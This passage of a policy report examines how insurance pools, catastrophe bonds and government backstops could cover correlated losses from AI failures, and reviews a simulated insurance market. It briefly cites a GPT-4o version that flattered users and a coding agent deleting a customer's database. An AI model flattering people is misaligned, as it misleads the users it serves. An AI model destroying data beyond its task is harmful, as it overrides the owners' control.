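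Stock markets also show how a breaker can make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Trading ended early on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Some investors had apparently hurried to sell before the next halt. Purchasing agents might similarly rush to place orders if they could tell that a supplier's system was about to stop.

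### Rerouting and overload

Automatic rerouting to a backup provider can spread a failure if the backup can't handle the extra work. Suppose three providers receive the following traffic, in thousands of requests a second:

| Provider | Most it can handle | Normal traffic | A fails and its users switch to B | B fails and everyone switches to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
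| C | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

Provider A's failure has now stopped all three, although B and C had no faults themselves. Retries would make the overload worse. If each program retries a failed request three times, A's 40,000 requests a second could become 160,000.

B and C have room for 20 between them, so a safe system would reroute half of A's requests and hold back the rest. If all of A's traffic were split evenly between them, each would receive 50 and can handle only 40. Hospitals could go first, while retailers passed refund questions to employees or asked customers to wait. Programs should also wait longer before retrying after each failed attempt.

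A deployer has little reason to hold back, because its customers are waiting. A pool could make an agreed order of priority a condition of cover, but it could not control deployers outside the pool. Model providers could control those deployers more easily by limiting how much new traffic they accept in an emergency.

### Obstacles to sharing

Companies don't want competitors or customers to learn about their failures. Removing names helps, but a report about an airline's chatbot and an unusual lawsuit may identify the company anyway. In such cases, the central body could publish only the cause and the remedy. Insurers want to keep claims data private because it can help them set better prices than their rivals. Trout and colleagues argue that AI data loses its value within months, so insurers would give up little by sharing it. That is plausible, but cyber insurers also worked with fast-changing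 technology and took many years to cooperate. Trout and colleagues accept that developers are unlikely to volunteer embarrassing near misses, and want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

Lawyers may discourage written findings about AI failures, as some have after cyberattacks, because an injured customer could use them in court. A company might fear that lawsuit more than a delayed payment, even if its insurer refused to pay a large claim without a technical report. Trout and colleagues want governments to change the rules on evidence so that companies have less reason to suppress their findings. A careful rule would protect the report written for the shared database but leave the original chatbot records available to the court. If those records were protected too, the database could help future customers but make it harder for those already harmed to prove their case.

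American law already protects some sharing of information about cyberattacks, but the protection has been unreliable. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the government's plans for AI security depend heavily on a 2015 information-sharing law. Congress has kept that law in force through short extensions, one of which lasted only until 30 January 2026, according to FDD (2026), another think tank. In November the law was again close to expiring. The government has also set up a new council where companies can discuss threats to critical infrastructure, but it lacks the legal protections of the council it replaced, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

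Competition law is a smaller obstacle for insurers than they sometimes suggest. Trout and colleagues say that a US law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, lets insurers pool claims data, and that rivalry between insurers is the main barrier to doing so. Agreeing on minimum requirements for customers is legally riskier than pooling data. Deployers can warn one another that a model has a fault, but they might break the law if they agreed to boycott its provider. An independent body could reduce the legal risk by collecting the reports and keeping prices and business plans out of them.

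A central store of incident reports would also attract attackers, especially if it listed unfixed flaws and the companies that had them. Much of the data, such as how often a chatbot invents answers, wouldn't help anyone break in. The body could disclose security flaws only to those able to fix them until a fix was ready, and then delete details it no longer needed, as NASA does with its original reports.

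The map of dependencies is harder to protect because its purpose is to show which failure would hurt the most companies. The central body could record only how many members use each model. It would send every warning to all members, and software at each company would check whether it applied. Attackers who broke in would learn which models were popular, but not which companies used them.

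## Pools and government backstops proposed for AI

Warnings and circuit breakers can stop a failure from growing, but someone still has to pay for the damage already done. The 1,000 deployers in the earlier example would collect $30 million a year and owe one another $1 billion if their shared model failed. Insurers have faced losses far larger than their premiums before, mostly after bombings and storms, and responded by asking governments for financial backing or selling part of the risk to investors.

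### Pool Re

In April 1992 an IRA bomb wrecked the Baltic Exchange and much of the surrounding street in the City of London. In response, reinsurers withdrew terrorism cover for commercial property in Britain, and insurers prepared to exclude it too because they could no longer pass on the risk. Banks rarely lend against buildings that nobody will insure, so the government and the insurance industry set up Pool Re in 1993.

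Pool Re is a mutual that reinsures its members, the companies that insure commercial property. After a bombing, the building's insurer pays its own share of the claim. Pool Re pays the rest from a fund built up from members' premiums, and since 2015 it has also bought private reinsurance. If all of that ran out, the Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it still owed. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee and would repay any loan from later premiums.

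Pool Re's founders also had to stop insurers from reinsuring only the offices most likely to be bombed. Members therefore had to offer terrorism cover to any commercial property customer who asked, and to reinsure all of that business with Pool Re. The pool has paid more than £600 million in claims and has never needed the Treasury's money.

### The American terrorism programme

Until the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers mostly covered terrorism without charging for it. They then rushed to exclude it. According to Trout and colleagues, this halted major construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft, because many bank loans required insurance that companies could no longer buy. In November 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the federal government to help with the claims.

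Suppose an attack costs insurers more than $200 million in total, the threshold for the programme to pay. One insurer has $600 million of claims, and the year before it collected $500 million in premiums for the types of policy the programme covers. It pays a deductible of 20% of those premiums, or $100 million. The government pays 80% of the remaining $500 million of claims, so the insurer bears $200 million and the government $400 million. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year. The Treasury can later recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies, and in some cases the law requires it to.

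The programme has never paid a claim. Unlike Pool Re, it charges insurers nothing in advance. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and say it appears to have created moral hazard.

Congress meant the US terrorism insurance programme to last three years, but extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. It lapsed for nearly two weeks in January 2015 because Congress missed the deadline. The 2019 extension runs until 31 December 2027. A one-year policy that starts in July 2027 would outlast it, so insurers have a reason to add clauses that cancel the terrorism cover if the programme ends.

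Copying this programme for AI would be difficult in practice because the deductible depends on premiums, and insurers collect very little in premiums for AI. An insurer with $10 million in AI premiums would have a deductible of $2 million, leaving the government to pay 80% of nearly all losses above that. Basing the deductible on all cyber and liability premiums would fix this, but insurers that had excluded AI would then need separate treatment.

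Someone would also have to decide which losses a backstop covered. The Treasury Secretary certifies acts of terrorism, which are usually easy to recognise, but if a retailer's chatbot starts inventing refunds, the fault may lie in the provider's update or the retailer's instructions. An investigator would need detailed records from the retailer to determine which. Trout and colleagues discuss the same problem for insurers that want to exclude provider failures. If a backstop paid only for provider failures, retailers and their insurers would both gain by blaming the model.

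### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond transfers risk to investors instead of the state. Suppose a pool of AI deployers sells a three-year bond for $200 million. The investors' money goes into a trust, and the pool pays them 7% a year on top of what the trust earns. If a defined event occurs, such as an outage of more than 24 hours at a named model provider, the pool keeps the $200 million. Otherwise the investors get it back.

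The pool can be sure of the money because it is already in the trust. But if the event has a 1% chance each year, the pool pays $14 million a year to cover an expected loss of $2 million. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market.

The event that triggers a catastrophe bond's payout is harder to choose for AI than for hurricanes. An outage clause would pay nothing if the model stayed online but gave bad answers. A clause that paid whenever a provider withdrew an update would have paid out in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, although nobody has reported insured losses from that episode. Leung and colleagues think no AI catastrophe bond exists because there is no accepted trigger.

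Some researchers hope the price of such bonds would reveal what investors know about the chance of an AI disaster. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do. An issuer would still need costly tests to convince buyers.

AI bonds might also lack the main attraction of ordinary catastrophe bonds, which is that the events that trigger them, such as a hurricane in Florida, have little effect on the stock market. Trout and colleagues report that leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 stock index since ChatGPT appeared. An AI failure serious enough to trigger a bond could also reduce the value of the stocks its investors own, so they would probably demand more than 7%.

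### The designs for AI

The proposals for AI combine these methods with the mutuals and shared liability used in earlier industries. Trout wants a law requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He expects it to encourage a single specialised insurer to form, ideally a mutual. Trout and colleagues propose a similar mutual as part of a larger tower of cover that also includes reinsurers, bond investors and the government.

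*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes separate pools for financial services, health care and human resources, modelled on the shipping clubs and including both AI vendors and deployers. Leung and colleagues consider a voluntary alternative called the risk retention group, a liability insurer owned by similar businesses. In 2025, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed shared residual liability, under which the rest of the industry would pay the damages that a bankrupt AI company could not. CSIS, the Washington think tank, favours a federal backstop introduced in stages.

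| Design | Who takes part | Losses covered | Source of money | Power over members | If many losses share a cause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual under a narrow mandate | A few leading developers, by law | Catastrophes | Members | Inspection, conditions of cover, refusal | A few large companies share the bill | Needs a new law and could hinder newcomers |
| Layered tower | Developers, insurers, investors, government | Catastrophes | Private money first, public money for the excess | The mutual's standards and the government's conditions | Investors and the state take the excess | All the layers must agree on what happened |
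| Sector pools | Vendors and larger deployers, by law | Harm to other people in one sector | Contributions and reinsurance | Safety tiers, suspension, recovery of costs | The pools share large claims | All the pools may depend on the same model |
| Risk retention group | Similar businesses, by choice | Members' liability | Premiums and reinsurance | Members set the rules | Reinsurers pay above the group's share | Similar members often have the same suppliers |
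| Shared residual liability | Advanced AI developers | Damages the responsible company cannot pay | Charges after the loss | Mostly peer pressure | The other companies may also be short of money | Nobody sets money aside beforehand |
| Catastrophe bond | An insurer or pool, and investors | One defined event | Investors' money in a trust | None | Pays in full if the event occurs | No accepted trigger |
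| Federal backstop | Private insurers and the state | Losses above private cover | Taxpayers, perhaps with fees or a later levy | Conditions for receiving help | The state can borrow and spread the cost over years | Moral hazard and political difficulty |

### Why some of the designs are compulsory

Voluntary pools suffer from adverse selection, and judgment-proof companies have little reason to join them. Trout's mandate and Afroze's pools deal with both problems by making membership compulsory, but they apply to very different companies.

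Trout contrasts his plan, a narrow mandate for very large policies, with a broad, shallow and permissive mandate. If a law required every company that uses AI to carry $1 million of cover from any insurer, it would create a huge number of policies too small to justify a thorough inspection, and would leave most of the losses from a catastrophe uninsured. Trout's plan would give one insurer a strong reason to study a few companies closely.

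He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive. Otherwise, a developer could move $1 billion into its own subsidiary and call it insurance. Victims might be more likely to be paid, but no outsider would have money at stake or a reason to inspect the developer.

Afroze would set different membership thresholds for different uses of AI. An employer would have to join if AI made more than 10,000 employment decisions for it each year, and a vendor if its systems processed more than 100,000 credit applications. Afroze suggests starting with voluntary pools, perhaps in finance, and making them compulsory over several years. The voluntary period would show whether the pools could pay claims, but the first members might be unusually risky, so a poor early record would not prove that a compulsory pool would fail.

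### How a sector pool would work

Suppose an AI hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants. Under Afroze's plan, an applicant would claim from the human resources pool instead of suing the employer or the vendor, and would not have to prove which of them was at fault. The pool might pay a fixed amount based on the seniority of the job, plus more for proven extra losses. It could then recover the money from an employer that had ignored the required human oversight or a vendor that had hidden a known flaw.

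This would help people who can't tell whose software rejected them, although they would still need to know that a discriminatory system was involved. Victims would also not have to wait through a long dispute between vendor and deployer before receiving anything.

Vendors and deployers would elect the board and employ professional managers to run the pool. Members would pay more if their AI affected more people, and less if they had regular bias audits or continuous monitoring. The pool would publish the pricing formula so that an employer could work out how much money a better safeguard would save. The pool could suspend coverage for members that fell below its standards.

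Afroze argues that a mutual gives its members a reason to be careful because they all pay when one of them has a large loss. But that reason becomes very weak in a big pool where members pay equal shares. Risk-rated contributions would encourage more care, as would the power to recover costs from the member responsible, unless that member lacked the assets to pay.

The plan for large claims closely follows that of the shipping clubs. Each sector pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part from $50 million to $500 million, and reinsurers would pay anything above that. This suits a single enormous claim such as the *Dali*'s, but a faulty hiring model would produce many modest ones. If 2,000 employers each owed $300,000, the total would be $600 million. If the layers applied to each claim separately, the human resources pool would pay all of it, because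 no claim would reach $50 million.

The contracts could instead treat claims that share a cause as a single event. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider such aggregation clauses and to define what links the claims. If the three pools shared equally, the human resources pool would then pay $200 million, the other two $150 million each, and reinsurers $100 million.

Even that would not help much if the same model also failed in finance and health care. If each sector had $600 million of losses, each pool would keep $50 million and send $450 million to the shared layer. Each would also owe a third of the $1.35 billion in that layer, which is $450 million, so it would pay $500 million, the same as if it had shared nothing. The remaining $100 million per sector would depend on the reinsurers, which have their own reasons to exclude failures of this kind.

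### Whether deployers can form a mutual

Leung and colleagues point out that a pool of AI users is hard to define. Pool Re covers terrorist damage to commercial property in one country, but an AI pool might have to cover both a bank's loan decisions and a retailer's refund promises. In a few years, nearly every company might qualify as a deployer.

The shipping clubs cover tens of thousands of ships, so size alone is not the obstacle to pooling AI risks. But surveyors can inspect most of those ships for similar faults, and each owner belongs to a club that knows the business. AI deployers would probably need to form similarly specialized groups, such as one for hospitals that use AI to read scans.

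American deployers could form a risk retention group without new legislation. A 1986 federal law allows a group licensed in one state to insure members in every state. The group's members must have similar businesses or liabilities, which pushes deployers towards single-industry groups. Leung and colleagues expect such a group to pay routine claims itself and buy reinsurance for the largest ones.

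The law limits these groups to liability insurance. A group could pay customers if a member's chatbot misled them, but it could not compensate a member if a coding agent deleted the member's own database. State guarantee funds, which help policyholders when an ordinary insurer fails, do not protect members of these groups.

Hospitals that do the same work are easy to inspect and price together, but they are also likely to buy the same scan-reading software, so one fault could lead to claims from many of them at once. Members of a mixed group would use more suppliers, but the group would understand each member less well. A mixed group could limit the share of its cover that depends on any one model, or require a tested backup. A specialised group of hospitals could do so only if enough suitable products existed.

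A deployers' mutual is therefore most promising for losses that begin with a deployer's own mistakes, such as poor instructions or missing supervision. These losses are partly independent of one another, and other companies in the industry can judge what careful use looks like. The mutual would help little if a model that all the members use failed, because they would all need money at the same time.

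### Moving the pool to the providers

Suppose the provider had to compensate its 1,000 customers for their $1 billion of losses, and it belonged to a mutual with two other providers of the same size. The customers' simultaneous losses would become a single loss at one company. The other two providers would still be in business and could pay two-thirds of the bill, so each of the three would owe about $333 million.

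The provider would also have more reason to prevent the failure. In the earlier example, $100,000 of extra testing a year would have saved the deployers $1 million in total, but no deployer would have paid for it alone. A provider that bore a third of the loss would save about $333,000, so it would pay for the tests even in a mutual with equal shares. Premiums that reflected the testing could give the provider nearly the full saving.

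A developers' mutual would not normally cover these losses, because it can pay only claims against its members, and providers do not normally owe their customers compensation, given their narrow indemnities. Trout's proposal would not necessarily change this, because he is mainly concerned with catastrophes that injure outsiders. A faulty update that cost thousands of retailers money might therefore fall outside the developers' mutual and also be too large for the retailers' own pool.

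Legislators could close this gap by making providers liable for defined failures, such as changing a model without testing or announcing the change. Providers would pass the cost on in their prices. If the expected loss were $10 million a year across 1,000 customers, each would pay about $10,000 more a year, plus its share of the mutual's cost of capital. Customers would need to keep a deductible, or they would have little reason to maintain a backup model.

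A providers' mutual would still offer little protection against anything that hit all its members, such as a jailbreak that works on every model. If its three members each owed $1 billion, each would end up paying its own $1 billion. The worst scenarios would also cost far more than that. Trout and colleagues put the health-related cost of COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion, a figure they cite because some experts fear that AI could help terrorists release a disease. A mutual could pay almost none of that, but it could still inspect its members for the weaknesses that might lead to such a disaster.

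Trout and colleagues do not expect ordinary insurers to supply most of the capacity for such risks. They see cover for deployers as a testing ground where insurers could develop audits and collect incident data on ordinary chatbots and agents before taking on the developers' largest risks. They think insurers could offer businesses coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if they work together on these audits and data. Some of the people making this forecast sell AI insurance.

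### Making competitors pay after a bankruptcy

Under shared residual liability, developers jointly cover damages that one of them can't pay, without needing an insurer. Suppose one of five developers has $8 billion of assets and causes $20 billion of damage. It pays the $8 billion, and if the other four split the rest equally, they owe $3 billion each. Trout and colleagues think such a rule would encourage the industry to police itself, since every company would have a stake in its rivals' safety.

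Residual liability resembles the mutual guarantees of Indiana's banks, but it lacks the common board through which those banks could restrain one another. An AI developer that owed money for a rival's mistake would also want to restrain that rival, but two competitors that inspected each other's models and agreed on what to release could restrict competition. Residual liability would probably need an inspection body as well, which would make it much like Trout's mutual.

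The other developers would also be billed at a bad time, just after a disaster that might have scared away their customers and investors. A mutual that collected premiums beforehand would already have at least some of the money.

Liability rules affect all of these designs. Trout and colleagues favour strict liability for certain catastrophes. They also discuss exclusive liability, under which victims can sue only one designated party, though that party could still seek repayment from others by contract.

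Scholars disagree about punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. Barring them would make an insurer's possible loss easier to estimate. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the report's co-authors, wants to expand them after near misses. If a model does $1 million of damage in an incident that could easily have cost more than its developer was worth, a court could also charge the developer for the larger danger. This would give developers a reason to take care before a catastrophe that no court could make them pay for, but a judge would have to estimate how close they had come to one.

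### What a government backstop adds

A government can promise to pay without holding the money in advance, because it can borrow after a disaster. In the earlier example, each deployer paid $103,000 a year for full private cover, or $28,000 if the pool paid at most $100 million for a shared model's failure. If the government promised the other $900 million and charged only its expected cost, each deployer would pay another $9,000 a year, for a total of $37,000.

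Part of the $66,000 difference comes from taxpayers taking a risk without the extra payment investors demand for it, rather than from efficiency. If the government underestimated the chance of failure, which is likely for an event with no history, even the $9,000 would be too low.

Leung and colleagues think a backstop has the highest moral hazard of the structures they compare, and they would require insurers and deployers to bear part of each loss. Trout and colleagues argue that much of the moral hazard already exists, because people expect governments to rescue important industries and help disaster victims, and no government can credibly promise to refuse. An explicit backstop lets the government ask for something in return, such as premiums, security requirements or more openness. The government could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of how much a model helps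 attackers, which no private auditor could produce.

The stronger argument depends on whether the government would impose those conditions. The American terrorism programme charges nothing in advance, and the owners of Michigan's fuel tanks came to see cleanup money as an entitlement. Pool Re, by contrast, pays for its guarantee and has gradually brought private reinsurers back. Trout and colleagues use the Price-Anderson Act as their main model and describe its third layer as the government's, although Congress has not set an amount for it.

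Introducing a backstop in stages, as CSIS favours, could reduce the risk of promising too much too early. The government could, for instance, collect data on insurers' exposure before covering any losses, then start with a low limit and a high deductible. But if a disaster happened during the early stages, the backstop would cover little or none of the losses, and Congress might then rush to write a more generous one.

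### The $100 billion scenario

Trout and colleagues argue for preparation with a scenario in which an AI catastrophe does about $100 billion of direct damage and reduces economic output by several trillion dollars. They reach the larger figure by assuming that the disaster starts an economic slowdown and that insurers worsen it by withdrawing cover. Companies would stop using AI because they had lost trust in it or because their purchasing departments required insurance that nobody sold.

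Their main historical example is the September 11 attacks of 2001. They value the lives lost at $14 billion and the property destroyed at $42 billion, in 2026 dollars. Estimates of the total cost, including lost output, are around $150 billion, or 2.7 times the direct damage. Consumer fear caused most of the extra loss, and insurers probably added to it by withdrawing coverage.

At the same ratio, $100 billion of direct AI damage would lead to about $270 billion in total losses. Reaching $3 trillion would require a ratio of 30, so the 2001 attacks support the idea that indirect losses can exceed direct ones, but not that the total could reach trillions. For the larger figure, Trout and colleagues rely on models of huge cyberattacks, which estimate lost output in North America and Europe over five years. These models also describe hypothetical scenarios, since no cyberattack has caused losses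 that large.

They also argue that AI is unusually important to the economy. Technology companies were on course to spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and by some estimates AI investment added more than a percentage point to American growth in 2025. If a catastrophe ended an investment boom, the fall in output could be many times the direct damage. A loss of three trillion dollars over five years would be roughly 1% of North American and European output in that time, which is plausible for a recession. But disappointing profits could also end the boom, and an insurance pool would not prevent that.

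The scenario is best read as what could happen if several things went wrong together, and nobody has given it a probability. A backstop would address only the part of the loss caused by insurers withdrawing, and the 2001 figures do not show how large that part was. Property insurance premiums rose by about 5% after the attacks, which seems too little to explain much of the loss. The sudden lack of terrorism cover probably mattered more.

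### A simulated insurance market

Researchers have tried simulating a pool because there is no real one to study. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (August 2026), Yuan, Wei and colleagues created 300 imaginary firms in 11 industries and ran them for 300 simulated days. A language model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether each firm would use AI, which of four vendors it would choose and whether it would buy insurance. Four private insurers offered cover, with a fifth as a last resort.

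The losses came from a real AI agent that performed 68,058 office tasks, such as updating records and deleting old files, in isolated test folders. A program checked the results and found 5,796 failures, about 8.5%. Fixed rules then converted each failure into a dollar amount. Before adjustments for the firm and the task, an incomplete task cost $300 and a destructive file operation cost $12,000.

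The researchers ran the economy three times with insurance and three times without, using the same firms and the same task failures in each pair. They also ran it with insurance but replaced the language model's decisions with written rules.

| Average at the end of a run | Language model decides, no insurance | Language model decides, insurance on sale | Written rules decide, insurance on sale |
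|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Firms with insurance | None | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankruptcies among 300 firms | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

Insurance raised the use of AI by 9.4 percentage points when the language model made the decisions. There were four bankruptcies in the three insured runs and 13 in the uninsured ones. The total capital of all the firms, vendors and insurers ended about 2% higher with insurance. Insurers collected $7.8 million in premiums and paid $4.7 million in claims, so insured firms as a group paid more than they got back. The increase in total capital came from firms that used AI more or stayed in business longer.

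Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 14 tests, changing one assumption each time, such as the price of insurance or the severity of losses. Insurance increased the use of AI in every test without increasing bankruptcies, though each test used only one pair of runs.

The results were less encouraging when the firms followed written rules. These firms could buy insurance too, but they bought half as much and went bankrupt about as often as the uninsured firms that the language model controlled. Yuan and colleagues do not report a matching run with written rules and no insurance, so insurance may still have helped somewhat. But the size of the benefit clearly depends on how the imaginary firms decide, and nobody has checked either version against the decisions of real firms.

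The simulation also partly assumed the increase in AI use that it measured. When no insurance was on sale, evidence that a firm's neighbours were using AI counted for 20% less. Insurance also slightly lowered the score that a firm needed before it could adopt AI. These assumptions may be reasonable guesses about real managers.

The simulation could not have shown that insurance makes failures rarer, because the same tasks failed whether or not a firm was insured. Yuan and colleagues deliberately kept moral hazard and adverse selection fixed. Insurers in the model set prices and paid claims but did not inspect anyone or require better safeguards.

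The simulation also contained no failure that hit many customers of one vendor at the same time. Fear could spread from firm to firm, and insurance reduced it, but technical failures did not spread. The researchers name a shock to a whole vendor and delayed payment of claims as important next tests. Insurers in the simulation paid valid claims before the program checked whether a firm was bankrupt, whereas a real company might have to survive months of dispute before being paid. The simulation therefore provides some evidence that prompt payment can save firms with little cash from separate losses, but none about the correlated losses that the larger pools and backstops are meant to cover.

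### What exists so far

Leung and colleagues surveyed the market up to May 2026 and found that no reinsurance pool, catastrophe bond or government backstop for AI failures had formed. That summer, Trout and colleagues still described a developers' mutual as an idea for the future and called their treatment of catastrophic cover preliminary. No announcement of an AI pool appears in the proposals and studies published since.

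Leung and colleagues expect the easiest institutions to appear first. Providers already offer narrow indemnities, and deployers can already arrange a second supplier. Captives, mutuals and risk retention groups would come next, in industries whose members use AI in similar ways. Reinsurance pools and catastrophe bonds would have to wait for enough incident data to define a trigger. A government backstop would come last, probably after a large loss had persuaded politicians that private insurers could not cope.

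They list signs to watch for over the following one to two years, starting with limits on what insurers pay for provider failures and the first experiments with captives or risk retention groups. They say they would be proved wrong if a major provider failed, many companies lost money, and insurers carried on much as before, because that would show that correlated losses are a smaller problem than the designers of these pools suppose.
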